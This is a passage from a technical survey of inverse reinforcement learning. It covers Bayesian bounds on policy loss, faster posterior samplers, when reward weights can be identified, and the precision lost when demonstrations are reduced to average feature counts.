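No policy on these grids can lose more than 10, so all three theoretical bounds are vacuous. The theoretical guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the bound of 0.94 that the posterior method gave after one demonstration. The posterior method's 95th-percentile bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of cases, and its 99th-percentile bound was in all cases.

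Unlike the theoretical guarantee, however, the posterior bound depends on a model of how the expert errs. When the expert took a random action 20% of the time, setting α to 50 made the posterior bound fall below the true loss in many cases. Values of α above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than the baseline.

In a second experiment, Brown and Niekum ranked three driving policies after a single 100-step demonstration of safe driving. The demonstrator changed lanes at random while avoiding other cars and staying on the road. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

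| Policy | Collisions | Feature-expectation bound | Posterior bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores traffic | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, aims for cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-expectation bound ranks the only safe policy last. Collisions are rare compared with time spent in each lane, so the largest difference in μ usually comes from lane use, and the two dangerous policies match the demonstrator's lane use more closely. The state-action pairs show when the demonstrator changed lanes, which is evidence that it was avoiding cars. But the two bounds also treat θ differently. The feature-expectation bound allows the worst possible weights, while the other allows only plausible ones, so some of the improvement might remain if an observer computed a posterior from μ̂ alone.

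Brown and Niekum found that the posterior was sensitive to state-action pairs that occurred much more often than others, so they deleted duplicates instead of using the full counts. This probably does little harm when the expert is almost perfect, but it can discard most of the evidence when the expert is noisy. For example, if an expert takes c on seven visits to L and d on three, those choices alone give an estimate of θ = 0.85 at α = 1. Deleting duplicates leaves one c and one d, which give an estimate of 0.

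### Faster samplers

PolicyWalk has to keep solving decision problems because it starts from a reward and works out the action values. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go in the opposite direction. Given a full set of optimal action values, the Bellman equation gives the reward in one step:

r(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q∗(s′, a′).

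Their sampler, ValueWalk, therefore proposes action values, uses them directly in the likelihood, and converts them to a reward only to evaluate the prior. It can also compute the posterior's gradient, which lets it propose longer moves that it will probably accept. On a three-by-three grid with 50 recorded steps, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors. The table shows how many seconds each needed for the equivalent of one independent sample, and includes a version of PolicyWalk with the same longer moves.

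| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with longer moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks with continuous states, it took 2 to 19 hours. AVRIL, a 2021 method by Chan and van der Schaar that approximates the posterior, took 1 to 5 minutes but needed more demonstrations to reach the expert's level.

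Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also work with action values but replace sampling with a fitted approximation. They train a neural network to output a Gaussian distribution over Q∗, including correlations across actions and states, and convert it to an approximate distribution over rewards. AVRIL learns only a single estimate of Q∗, which makes its reward posterior too narrow.

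The comparison of the three methods used 100 random eight-by-eight grids, each with five demonstrations of at most five steps. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

| Method | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| Q-based variational inference | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

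The new method also learned two Atari games from raw screen images, with 20 demonstrations of each. It averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior, averaged 20.0 and 740.

All of these methods need state-action pairs from the demonstrations and cannot work from feature totals. On small grids they also use the known transition probabilities. In the continuous tasks, ValueWalk and Q-based variational inference also need the recorded next states, which they use to estimate the Bellman equation. The variational method can add transitions from the learner's own practice, which its developers recommend because the demonstrations contain little data on states the expert avoids.

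The learner can also choose which fragments to request. In a simulated moon-landing task, the learner picked starting states for the expert and received ten steps from each. It improved much faster than a learner that picked them at random.

Working backwards from most sets of action values gives a reward that is not a weighted sum of a few given features. The samplers avoid this problem by giving each state or state-action pair its own reward, or by using a flexible reward function. To get a posterior over a short list of weights θ, an observer would have to restrict the action values to those that some θ can produce.

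The value of α remains a weak point. In the main 2026 experiments, simulated Boltzmann experts produced the demonstrations, and the learner used the correct α. When Bajgar and colleagues varied the assumed value on small grids, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, an underestimate worked better than the true value.

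## Which reward weights can be identified

A sufficient statistic may not be enough to determine the reward weights θ. Some weights cannot be identified from any number of demonstrations, because different values would produce exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose a driver at a junction takes either an open road, which has no features, or a tunnel. The first feature equals 1 when the driver enters the tunnel, and the second equals 1 when the driver leaves it. Every driver who enters the tunnel also leaves it, so the feature count is (1, 1) for the tunnel and (0, 0) for the road. With γ = 1 and β = 1, a soft-optimal driver takes the tunnel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(θ₁ + θ₂))). The transitions are deterministic, so the average feature count is sufficient for θ. But the weights (−3, 2) and (0, −1) both sum to −1, so they give the tunnel the same probability, 0.27, and no number of demonstrations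 can distinguish them.

The exact μ can identify θ even when the average count from a finite sample is not a sufficient statistic. This happens in the random two-choice example, where a soft-optimal expert's μ rises steadily with θ.

### Potential shaping

Start with a reward that has a separate unknown number for every state and action. For a soft-optimal expert with γ below 1, rearranging the soft Bellman recursion gives

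r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, β and γ knows everything on the right except the soft values V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy does not constrain V. For any policy π that gives every action positive probability and any function v of the state, exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value.

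The formula with v in place of V gives the only candidate. To check that it works, substitute it into the soft Bellman recursion:

β log Σ_a exp([r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]/β) = β log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(v(s)/β) = v(s).

The last step holds because the action probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the recursion, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, and the corresponding soft-optimal policy is π.

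Now suppose two rewards r and r′ both explain π, and their soft values differ by ψ. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

r′(s, a) − r(s, a) = ψ(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′).

A change of this form is called potential shaping, and ψ is the potential. It subtracts γψ(s′) from the agent's reward on the transition into state s′ and adds ψ(s′) when the agent next acts, so the two terms cancel after discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged. For a soft-optimal expert, shaping is also the only ambiguity in the reward.

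On Abbeel and Ng's grid, an unrestricted reward has 65,536 numbers. The policy has three free probabilities in each of 16,384 cells, which fix 49,152 of those numbers and leave one, v, free in each cell. Setting v = 0 everywhere gives the reward β log π(a | s). An expert who ignored the future would behave the same way under this reward, so behaviour in a single environment isn't enough to determine whether an expert plans ahead.

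The same ambiguity remains for a Boltzmann expert, whose choice probabilities reveal how much worse each action is than the best one, but not V∗. An exactly optimal expert leaves much more undetermined. The courier who always took the ferry was consistent with a whole range of weight ratios, while a soft-optimal courier would reveal both weights. The log odds of delivering only the north parcel rather than staying at home, for example, are θ₁/β. (If the observer doesn't know β, the scale of θ remains unknown.)

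Economists encountered this problem earlier, in random-shock models that lead to the same choice probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the classical identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Economists usually solve the problem by assuming that the observer knows the reward of one action, the anchor action a₀, in every state. The formula for r(s, a₀) then becomes an equation for V with a single solution, and V determines all the other rewards. If the observer sets the anchor's reward to zero for convenience, the resulting reward still explains the behaviour perfectly but may be wrong.

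### Invisible directions

Linear features remove most of this ambiguity, because few shaping terms are weighted sums of the features. The weights θ and θ + v lead to the same behaviour exactly when, at every state and action the expert can reach,

v·φ(s, a) = ψ(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′)

for some potential ψ. If an episode ends, the potential there must be zero. Call such a v an invisible direction.

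In the tunnel example, the difference between (−3, 2) and (0, −1) is (−3, 3). This is a shaping term with a potential of 3 inside the tunnel and 0 elsewhere, since the driver loses 3 units of reward on entering and regains them on leaving.

Abbeel and Ng's 64 region features depend only on the cell, so a shaping term can match them only if the expected next potential is the same for all four moves. All the cells next to a given cell must then have the same potential. If an agent that walks into the outer wall stays put, the cells along the wall also have the same potential as their neighbours, so the potential is constant. A soft-optimal expert's behaviour would therefore identify all 64 weights, up to a constant added to all of them.

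Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test based on the feature-matching loss, J(θ) − θ·μ̂. It extends results for finite state spaces by Cao and colleagues and by Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, who published linear-algebraic conditions for identifiability in 2024. The test uses the loss's Hessian H(θ), the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For episodes of fixed length without discounting, they show that

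v·H(θ)v = (1/β) Σₜ E[A_v(sₜ, aₜ)²].

The expectation is over the soft-optimal policy for θ. A_v(s, a) is the expected total of v·φ after taking action a in state s, minus the average of that total over the policy's actions in s.

The kernel of the Hessian is the set of directions v with H(θ)v = 0. No term in the sum is negative, so v is in the kernel only if A_v is always zero, which means that the choice of action never changes the expected total of v·φ. If ψ(s) is that expected total from s onwards, then v·φ(s, a) = ψ(s) − Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′), so v·φ is a shaping term and v is invisible. Conversely, if v·φ is a shaping term, then A_v = 0 and v is in the kernel. Whether v·φ is a shaping term depends on the features and the environment, not on θ, so the kernel is the same at every θ.

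In the tunnel example, every entry of the Hessian is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the tunnel. This number changes with θ, but the kernel always consists of the multiples of (1, −1).

The kernel doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so an observer who knows the dynamics can find the unidentifiable directions of θ before recording any. The loss has positive curvature in every other direction, so the exact feature expectation determines everything about θ that the full policy would, provided that the expert is soft-optimal and the reward is linear in the features.

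In a random environment, a finite sample can make an invisible direction look informative. Suppose the second feature instead records whether the driver meets a queue in the tunnel, which happens half the time and is outside the driver's control. Behaviour identifies only θ₁ + θ₂/2, so the direction (−1, 2) is invisible. In 20 recordings, the driver takes the tunnel 10 times and meets a queue 7 times, so μ̂ = (0.5, 0.35). At θ = (−c, 2c), J stays at ln 2 while θ·μ̂ is 0.2c. The loss therefore falls without limit as c grows, and the fit gives queues an ever larger reward. The likelihood does not change in this direction. An observer who matches features should therefore fix the invisible directions first and fit only the rest.

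### New environments

An invisible direction does no harm if the learner only has to act in the expert's environment. But economists often infer preferences to predict how people would respond to a policy change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data provide little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences under the existing taxes and used them to compute the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax could raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. Such a prediction could be wrong if two sets of preferences fit the existing data equally well but imply different responses to the change.

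Suppose the driver can now also stop inside the tunnel, which ends the episode and has no features. Entering and stopping has a return of −3 under the weights (−3, 2) and 0 under (0, −1). The table shows a soft-optimal driver's choices with β = 1.

| Environment | Weights | Open road | Through the tunnel | Stop inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−3, 2) | 0.731 | 0.269 | not possible |
| Original | (0, −1) | 0.731 | 0.269 | not possible |
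| New | (−3, 2) | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| New | (0, −1) | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |

A learner that plans with the wrong weights can lose a lot of reward. The weights (0.5, −1.5) also sum to −1 and explain the original behaviour equally well, but the best plan under them is to stop inside. If the true weights are (−3, 2), this plan loses 3.

The prediction fails because a driver who stops inside never gets the deposit back. If the second feature also counted stopping inside as an exit, entering and stopping would be worth −1 under all of these weights, so the weights would agree in the new environment too. In general, all the weights that explain the expert lead to the same behaviour in a new environment exactly when every direction invisible in the old environment is also invisible in the new one. An observer who knows both sets of dynamics can check this by comparing the two kernels.

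A new environment can also let an agent reach states that the expert could not. The expert's demonstrations contain no evidence about the weight of a feature that occurs only in those states.

### Several experts

If two experts share the same reward but act in different environments, the observer can rule out any reward that fails to explain both experts' behavior. The reward is then identified up to changes that are shaping terms in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward.

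The two environments can differ in the discount factor alone. Suppose a second driver faces the original tunnel with γ = 1/2 and leaves it one step after entering. This driver takes the tunnel with probability 0.119 under (−3, 2) and 0.378 under (0, −1). The first driver's choices imply θ₁ + θ₂ = −1. If the second driver's choices imply θ₁ + θ₂/2 = −2, the only weights that satisfy both equations are (−3, 2).

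Cao and colleagues prove that two experts' policies identify even an unrestricted reward, up to an added constant, if the two environments share no shaping terms except constants. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, where T¹_a and T²_a contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, and they stack the resulting blocks for all actions. With |S| states, the stacked matrix has 2|S| columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Both results assume that the observer knows the experts' full policies.

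If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when no function of the state, other than a constant, has an expected next value that is the same for every action. To see why this is enough, suppose that potentials ψ₁ and ψ₂ give the same shaping term under γ₁ and γ₂. Then for every action a,

ψ₁(s) − ψ₂(s) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) g(s′), where g = γ₁ψ₁ − γ₂ψ₂.

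The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected next value of g doesn't either. By assumption, g must then be constant, and ψ₁ − ψ₂ equals the same constant. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ must both be constant.

Abbeel and Ng's grid satisfies this condition, by the same argument about neighbouring cells as before. Observing two experts with different discount factors would therefore identify all 65,536 values of an unrestricted reward on this grid, up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues note that, under the same condition, observing one expert is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state.

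No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. Rolland and colleagues call this part an exogenous variable and give the weather and stock market movements as examples. A driver may hate rain, but a penalty for every rainy day changes none of the driver's choices, so the driver's behaviour can't reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the driver's choices don't affect how much rain they experience, but it would matter if the observer wanted to predict whether the driver would move to a drier city. Partly for this reason, Rolland and colleagues also look for conditions under which a reward that explains two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment, even if the observer can't identify the true reward.

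With linear rewards, the observer only has to use the experts' demonstrations to distinguish between weight vectors. Rolland and colleagues add one column to their matrix for each of the d features. If the features are linearly independent, the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1 when some weights give a constant reward and 2|S| + d when none do. In the second case, the observer can recover the weights exactly.

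Their test again takes full policies as input, but for soft-optimal experts exact feature expectations are enough. The observer can add the two feature-matching losses. The Hessian of the sum is the sum of the two Hessians, and its kernel contains only the directions invisible in both environments.

Two environments can pass all these yes-or-no tests and still be almost too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated policies can then cause large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 guarantee for recovering reward weights required the expert to visit every state often enough. Their 2026 guarantee removes this requirement by measuring errors with the Hessian, so errors count for less in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

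### Deadlines and opponents

A deadline can have the same effect as a second expert. Suppose the driver in the original tunnel example has only one step left, so the episode ends just after the driver enters. Entering is then worth only θ₁, and the driver enters with probability 0.047 under (−3, 2) and 0.5 under (0, −1). With two steps left, the probability is 0.269 under both.

Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this case. They assume that the reward doesn't change over time, that the observer knows the reward for each final state, and that the agent could be in any state after some fixed number of steps. The observer can then identify the reward up to a constant if and only if different action sequences from the start produce |S| linearly independent vectors of expected discounted state visits, where |S| is the number of states.

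A deterministic environment meets these conditions if, for example, the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every state within d moves, and has at least d + 1 steps before the deadline. The observer needs a separate policy for each time step, so merging the recordings over time would lose the extra evidence.

In a game, an opponent's strategy is part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds with soft-optimal choices. One application is wildlife protection, where rangers choose patrols and poachers respond.

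Suppose a poacher can go to either of two sites with equally many animals or stay at home. The first feature is 1 at either site, and the second is 1 if a ranger is there. If the ranger visits each site half the time, both sites have average features (1, 1/2), so the poacher's choices identify only θ₁ + θ₂/2. For example, the weights (2, −4) and (0, 0) both make all three choices equally likely. If the ranger instead always patrols the first site, a poacher with weights (2, −4) and β = 1 goes to the second site 87% of the time, compared with 33% for weights (0, 0).

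For a fixed leader strategy, the follower's full response policy identifies d weights if and only if the differences between the actions' average features span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 actions. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in some games the leader cannot learn enough to plan well by repeating any single strategy, however many times. They instead have the leader deliberately vary its strategy. Its shortfall from the best possible return then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, apart from logarithmic factors, and they show that no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

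### Choosing one reward

With only one expert to observe, the observer has to choose among the rewards that explain that expert's behavior. Sometimes the algorithm's starting point determines the choice without the user noticing. In the original tunnel example, the gradient of the feature-matching loss always points along (1, 1), so gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (−0.5, −0.5), while from (−3, 3) it ends at (−3.5, 2.5). An economist who treats leaving the tunnel as an anchor action with reward zero gets (−1, 0). All three weight vectors explain the driver's behavior perfectly, but they put the return from stopping inside the tunnel at −0.5, −3.5 and −1, respectively.

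An alternative is to assume that the reward has a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) makes this assumption for rewards that may change over time, which are even harder to identify because every time step has its own potential. The input is the expert's full policy at each step, and the rewards that explain it are the solutions of a system of linear equations.

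The first assumption is that the reward rarely changes, so the algorithm looks for the solution with the fewest switches. It starts at the last step and finds the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain, then repeats this on the earlier steps until it reaches the start. This provably gives the fewest possible switches in polynomial time.

A poor choice of reward for a later stretch can't force extra switches earlier on, because adding the same potential at every step of the earlier stretch keeps its reward constant and can adjust it to any later values. Several rewards may still achieve the fewest switches, and if the expert's preferences drift gradually, the true reward may not be among them.

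Their second assumption is that a few features, unknown to the observer, explain the reward at every time step. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix that has one column of rewards per time step. This is hard to solve exactly, so they use a convex approximation. Even a perfect solution would leave the individual features ambiguous, because any invertible recombination of them, with the weights adjusted to match, gives the same rewards.

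The intended use can also guide the choice of reward. Shehab and colleagues mention a recent framework that selects the best reward for a given application, which may not explain the expert's behavior. In the tunnel example, suppose the observer knows that the weights add up to −1 and considers every value of θ₁ between −3 and 4 equally likely. The mean weights are then (0.5, −1.5). To maximize expected return in the new environment, the learner should plan with these weights and stop inside, for an average return of 0.5. To guard against the worst case, it should take the open road, because stopping inside could give a return of −3.

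## What is lost when demonstrations are compressed

An observer who keeps only the average feature count can often still identify θ from unlimited data, but with a finite number of demonstrations the estimate may be much less precise than one from the full recordings. The observer can also fail to notice that the demonstrations came from experts with different aims, that the designer left out a feature, or that the model of the expert is wrong.

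### Variation from choices and from luck

Suppose a soft-optimal expert provides n independent demonstrations, with γ = 1 and no invisible directions in θ. Feature counts differ between demonstrations because the expert's choices are random and the environment may be too. We can separate the two causes by tracking the expected total feature count as a trajectory unfolds. It equals μ before the start, then changes with the expert's random choices and any randomness in the environment.

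- When the expert takes action a in state s, it changes by A_φ(s, a), the expected remaining count after a minus the average over the expert's actions in s.
- When the environment picks the next state, it changes by δ_φ, the expected remaining count from that state minus the average over possible next states. A random starting state adds a change of the same kind.

At the end, the expected total is the actual count, so

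f(τ) − μ = Σₜ A_φ(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ δ_φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Each change has mean zero given everything that happened before it. The changes are therefore uncorrelated, and their covariances add up:

Cov[f(τ)] = βH + N.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this decomposition. The first term comes from the expert's choices and equals β times the Hessian H of the feature-matching loss. The matrix N comes from randomness in the start state and transitions, so it is zero in a deterministic environment with a fixed start.

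Feature matching chooses the θ̂ for which μ(π_θ̂) = μ̂. Since H is the rate at which μ(π_θ) changes with θ, the error for large n is approximately θ̂ − θ = H⁻¹(μ̂ − μ). The average μ̂ has covariance (βH + N)/n, which gives

Cov[θ̂] ≈ H⁻¹(βH + N)H⁻¹/n = βH⁻¹/n + H⁻¹NH⁻¹/n.

Maximum likelihood avoids the second term. The log-likelihood of a trajectory sums only the log-probabilities of the expert's choices, and its gradient, (1/β) Σₜ A_φ(sₜ, aₜ), has no contribution from luck. The covariance of this gradient is the Fisher information, H/β. For large n, the covariance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is the inverse of the Fisher information divided by n, or βH⁻¹/n.

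In the random two-choice example with θ = ln 3 and β = 1, the expert chooses a with probability 2/3 and, if it reaches L, chooses c with probability 3/4. The expected count is 3/8 after a and 0 after b, so the first choice contributes (2/3)(1/3)(3/8)² = 1/32 to the variance. The expert reaches L with probability 1/3, so the choice there contributes (1/3)(3/4)(1/4) = 1/16, and H = 1/32 + 1/16 = 3/32. After the expert chooses a, the coin flip raises or lowers the expected count by 3/8, so N = (2/3)(3/8)² = 3/32.

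The variance of θ̂ is therefore about 10.7/n for maximum likelihood and 21.3/n for feature matching, so feature matching needs about twice as many demonstrations for the same precision. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 2,130 demonstrations with feature matching and 1,070 with maximum likelihood.

The penalty increases with θ. In this example, the ratio of the two variances is √(1 + e^θ), which is 2 at θ = ln 3, 3 at θ = ln 8 and 4 at θ = ln 15. An expert that strongly prefers the feature takes it at almost every opportunity, so most of the variation in its feature count comes from chance.

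### How fast the error shrinks

These formulas are approximations for large n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a bound for finite samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, and once n is large enough, feature matching satisfies

(θ̂ − θ∗)·H(θ̂ − θ∗) ≤ C · [d∗ log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²)].

Here θ∗ is the best-fitting weight vector, C is a constant, B is an upper bound on the size of the feature totals, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The left side is a squared error that counts errors more heavily in directions of θ that affect behaviour more. It shrinks as 1/n, so doubling the number of demonstrations cuts the typical error in θ by about 30%.

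The effective dimension d∗ is the trace of H⁻¹Cov[f(τ)]. With k features and a soft-optimal expert, it equals βk plus the trace of H⁻¹N. In the random two-choice example, chance raises it from 1 to 2.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's also shrinks at the same 1/n rate, down to the divergence that remains at the best-fitting weights. Earlier bounds on this kind of error shrank only as 1/√n. The new bounds don't require the expert to be soft-optimal. If it isn't, though, more demonstrations only bring θ̂ closer to θ∗, whose policy may still describe the expert poorly.

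They also prove a matching lower bound for deterministic environments. For any method, including one that uses the full recordings, and any small region of possible weights, some θ in that region gives a squared error of at least cβk/n with probability at least one half. Keeping only the average therefore doesn't worsen the rate when the environment is deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal. However, c is only about 0.00014 in their proof, so the bound is little help in deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

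In a random environment, d∗ can be much larger than βk, and the upper and lower bounds no longer match. Maximum likelihood could probably close the gap, but its loss may not be convex, so it is still unknown whether any practical method can.

When the problem is small and there are many demonstrations, the observer can remove the noise caused by random state transitions and still use a convex loss. The observer estimates the expert's action probabilities from the state-action counts, uses the known dynamics to compute that policy's feature expectation, and matches this expectation instead of the empirical feature average μ̂. The error in the computed expectation comes only from randomness in the expert's choices and has covariance of about βH/n, so the estimate of θ has the same large-sample variance as maximum likelihood.

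In the earlier example with 24 recordings, matching the raw average gave estimates from −0.25 to 2.71, depending on how often the expert happened to reach L. The estimated policy is the same in every case and has a feature expectation of 1/4, so matching that expectation always gives ln 3. This method needs the state-action counts, and the large-sample argument doesn't apply if some relevant states have few or no recorded visits.

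### Reusing long recordings

Discounting can waste evidence too, especially when an observer has one long recording instead of many short ones. At γ = 0.95, all the steps after the first hundred together have less than 1% of the total weight, so the usual discounted count gives almost no weight to most of a 3,000-step recording.

In *Unbiased Efficient Feature Counts for Inverse RL*, Donahue, Crowe and colleagues propose starting a new segment whenever the expert returns to a possible starting state. In their first version, each segment runs to the end of the recording, and discounting restarts with each segment. In the second, they sum features without discounting but end each segment at random, with probability 1 − γ per step, which is equivalent to discounting.

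Both versions were tested on a simulated river with ten states, where the current pushes a swimmer backwards. Each of 200 runs used one 3,000-step recording. The table also includes LSTD-μ, an earlier regression method. The last two columns show the return of policies that Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm and a linear-programming method learned from the estimated counts.

| Estimate of feature counts | Reported L1 error | Return, max-margin | Return, linear programming |
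|---|---|---|---|
| Usual discounted count | 4.91 | 2.51 | 2.30 |
| LSTD-μ | 2.94 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Segments to the end | 1.08 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Segments of random length | 1.17 | 3.05 | 3.23 |

The preprint has only this one benchmark, and its error figures are inconsistent. The Euclidean errors are larger than the L1 errors for every method, which is impossible for the same vectors, so the columns may have been swapped. The segment methods still have much smaller errors in both columns and lead to better policies.

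Cutting a recording in this way requires the original order of states, so an observer who stored only the usual discounted count couldn't recover the segments.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs without estimating a reward or using the dynamics. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies a version in which the learner chooses from a set Π of candidate policies the one that gives the recorded actions the highest likelihood.

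The traditional worry about cloning is that an early mistake can lead the learner into states the expert never visited, where it makes further mistakes. For a deterministic expert, the usual analysis limits the learner's shortfall in return to the order of

BT log|Π|/n,

where T is the number of steps, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and the total return lies between 0 and B. By measuring the fit of whole trajectories, Foster and colleagues reduce this to B log|Π|/n. For a task with 1,000 steps, the new bound is a thousand times smaller.

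The improvement requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, and the factor of T returns if the learner has to fit a separate policy for each step. Experts who randomise their actions are also harder to clone. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T², unless a condition holds that is similar to being able to recover from a bad action with little loss of reward.

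Foster and colleagues varied the episode length in a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, rescaling the rewards so that different lengths were comparable. Longer episodes did not increase the learner's shortfall, and in BeamRider they slightly reduced it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare cloning with inverse reinforcement learning. In a deterministic environment, if each model can represent the expert, the error in the distribution of trajectories is proportional to k/n for both methods, where k is the number of policy parameters for cloning and the number of reward weights for inverse reinforcement learning. The better choice therefore depends on whether the expert's policy or its reward can be described with fewer parameters.

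On Abbeel and Ng's grid, a reward has 64 weights, while a policy with separate probabilities in every cell has 49,152 free parameters. Feature matching has a large advantage over cloning there if the expert is soft-optimal for a reward linear in the region features. Cloning can do better in the deterministic two-choice example when the expert always chooses a and then flips a coin in L, because it can learn this policy exactly. Feature matching instead gives the maximum-entropy policy, which ends the episode immediately a quarter of the time.

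Feature matching has another advantage if the true reward is linear in the features and the learner only has to match the expert's return, which then depends only on μ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, with continuous actions, errors in behavioural cloning can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A learner that uses the dynamics to match feature expectations avoids this growth, although the guaranteed bound on the gap in return shrinks only as 1/√n. The comparison is theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments.

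### Experts with different aims

Suppose one courier always delivers the north parcel, with a feature count of (1, 0), and another always delivers the south parcel, with a feature count of (0, 1). If each provides half of the demonstrations, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which describes neither courier's aim.

In the earlier courier problem, this average lies inside the polygon of achievable feature expectations, so no optimal courier with non-zero weights would produce it. A soft-optimal model with β = 1 fits the average at about θ = (1.34, 1.34), but it gives the ferry a probability of 37%, higher than any other option, although neither courier ever took it. A learner that matches this average while working for someone who only wants north deliveries, with weights (1, 0), earns 0.5, while the first courier would earn 1.

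Keeping one feature count per trajectory avoids this problem. Suppose each demonstration comes from an expert of type j with probability w_j, and each type has its own weights θ_j. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the probability of a trajectory is

P(τ) = Σ_j w_j exp([θ_j·f(τ) − V_j(s₀)]/β),

where V_j is the soft value function for type j. The probability depends on the trajectory only through f(τ), so the list of individual counts is sufficient for all the weights and shares. The average isn't sufficient, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials isn't linear in f(τ).

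A standard way to fit such a mixture is expectation–maximisation. The observer starts with a guess at each type's weights and uses that guess to compute the probability that each demonstration came from each type. The observer then refits each type's weights by ordinary feature matching, using an average that counts each demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type. The two steps repeat until the weights settle.

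For the two couriers, the single soft-optimal model gives each recorded choice a probability of 0.28. A mixture of two types can bring this close to 0.5, which makes a set of 20 recordings up to about 100,000 times as likely. The ferry is cancelled at random, and a cancelled trip has the same feature counts as a day at home, (0, 0). An observer who might have recorded ferry trips would therefore need the couriers' choices as well as their feature counts.

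Individual counts can also help an observer decide whether there are several types of expert. Suppose each demonstration contains ten separate choices between a north and a south delivery. Two specialists produce counts of (10, 0) and (0, 10). A single indifferent courier produces counts near (5, 5), and gets (10, 0) on average only once in 1,024 demonstrations. Both sets of demonstrations can average (5, 5), so the average alone may not distinguish them.

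With only one delivery per demonstration, the specialists and the indifferent courier would produce the same mix of counts, so the observer would need to know who made each demonstration to tell them apart. One count per demonstration also isn't enough if an expert's aim changes partway through. A courier who delivers five parcels in the north and then switches to the south for five more has a count of (5, 5), and only the order of deliveries shows the switch.

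### Missing features

Matching feature expectations guarantees the expert's return only for rewards that use the chosen features. Suppose the true reward also includes an omitted feature with weight w, whose expected count is ν for the learner and ν_E for the expert. The difference in return is then

θ·(μ − μ_E) + w(ν − ν_E).

Matching the expert's feature averages removes the difference in return due to the chosen features, but not the difference due to an omitted one. If the omitted feature counts near misses with cyclists and has a weight of −10, a learner that averages 0.05 more near misses per trip than the expert earns 0.5 less return per trip from that feature. This loss can't be detected from the averages of the chosen features. An observer who still has the recordings can count the near misses later and add the feature, provided the recordings include the cyclists.

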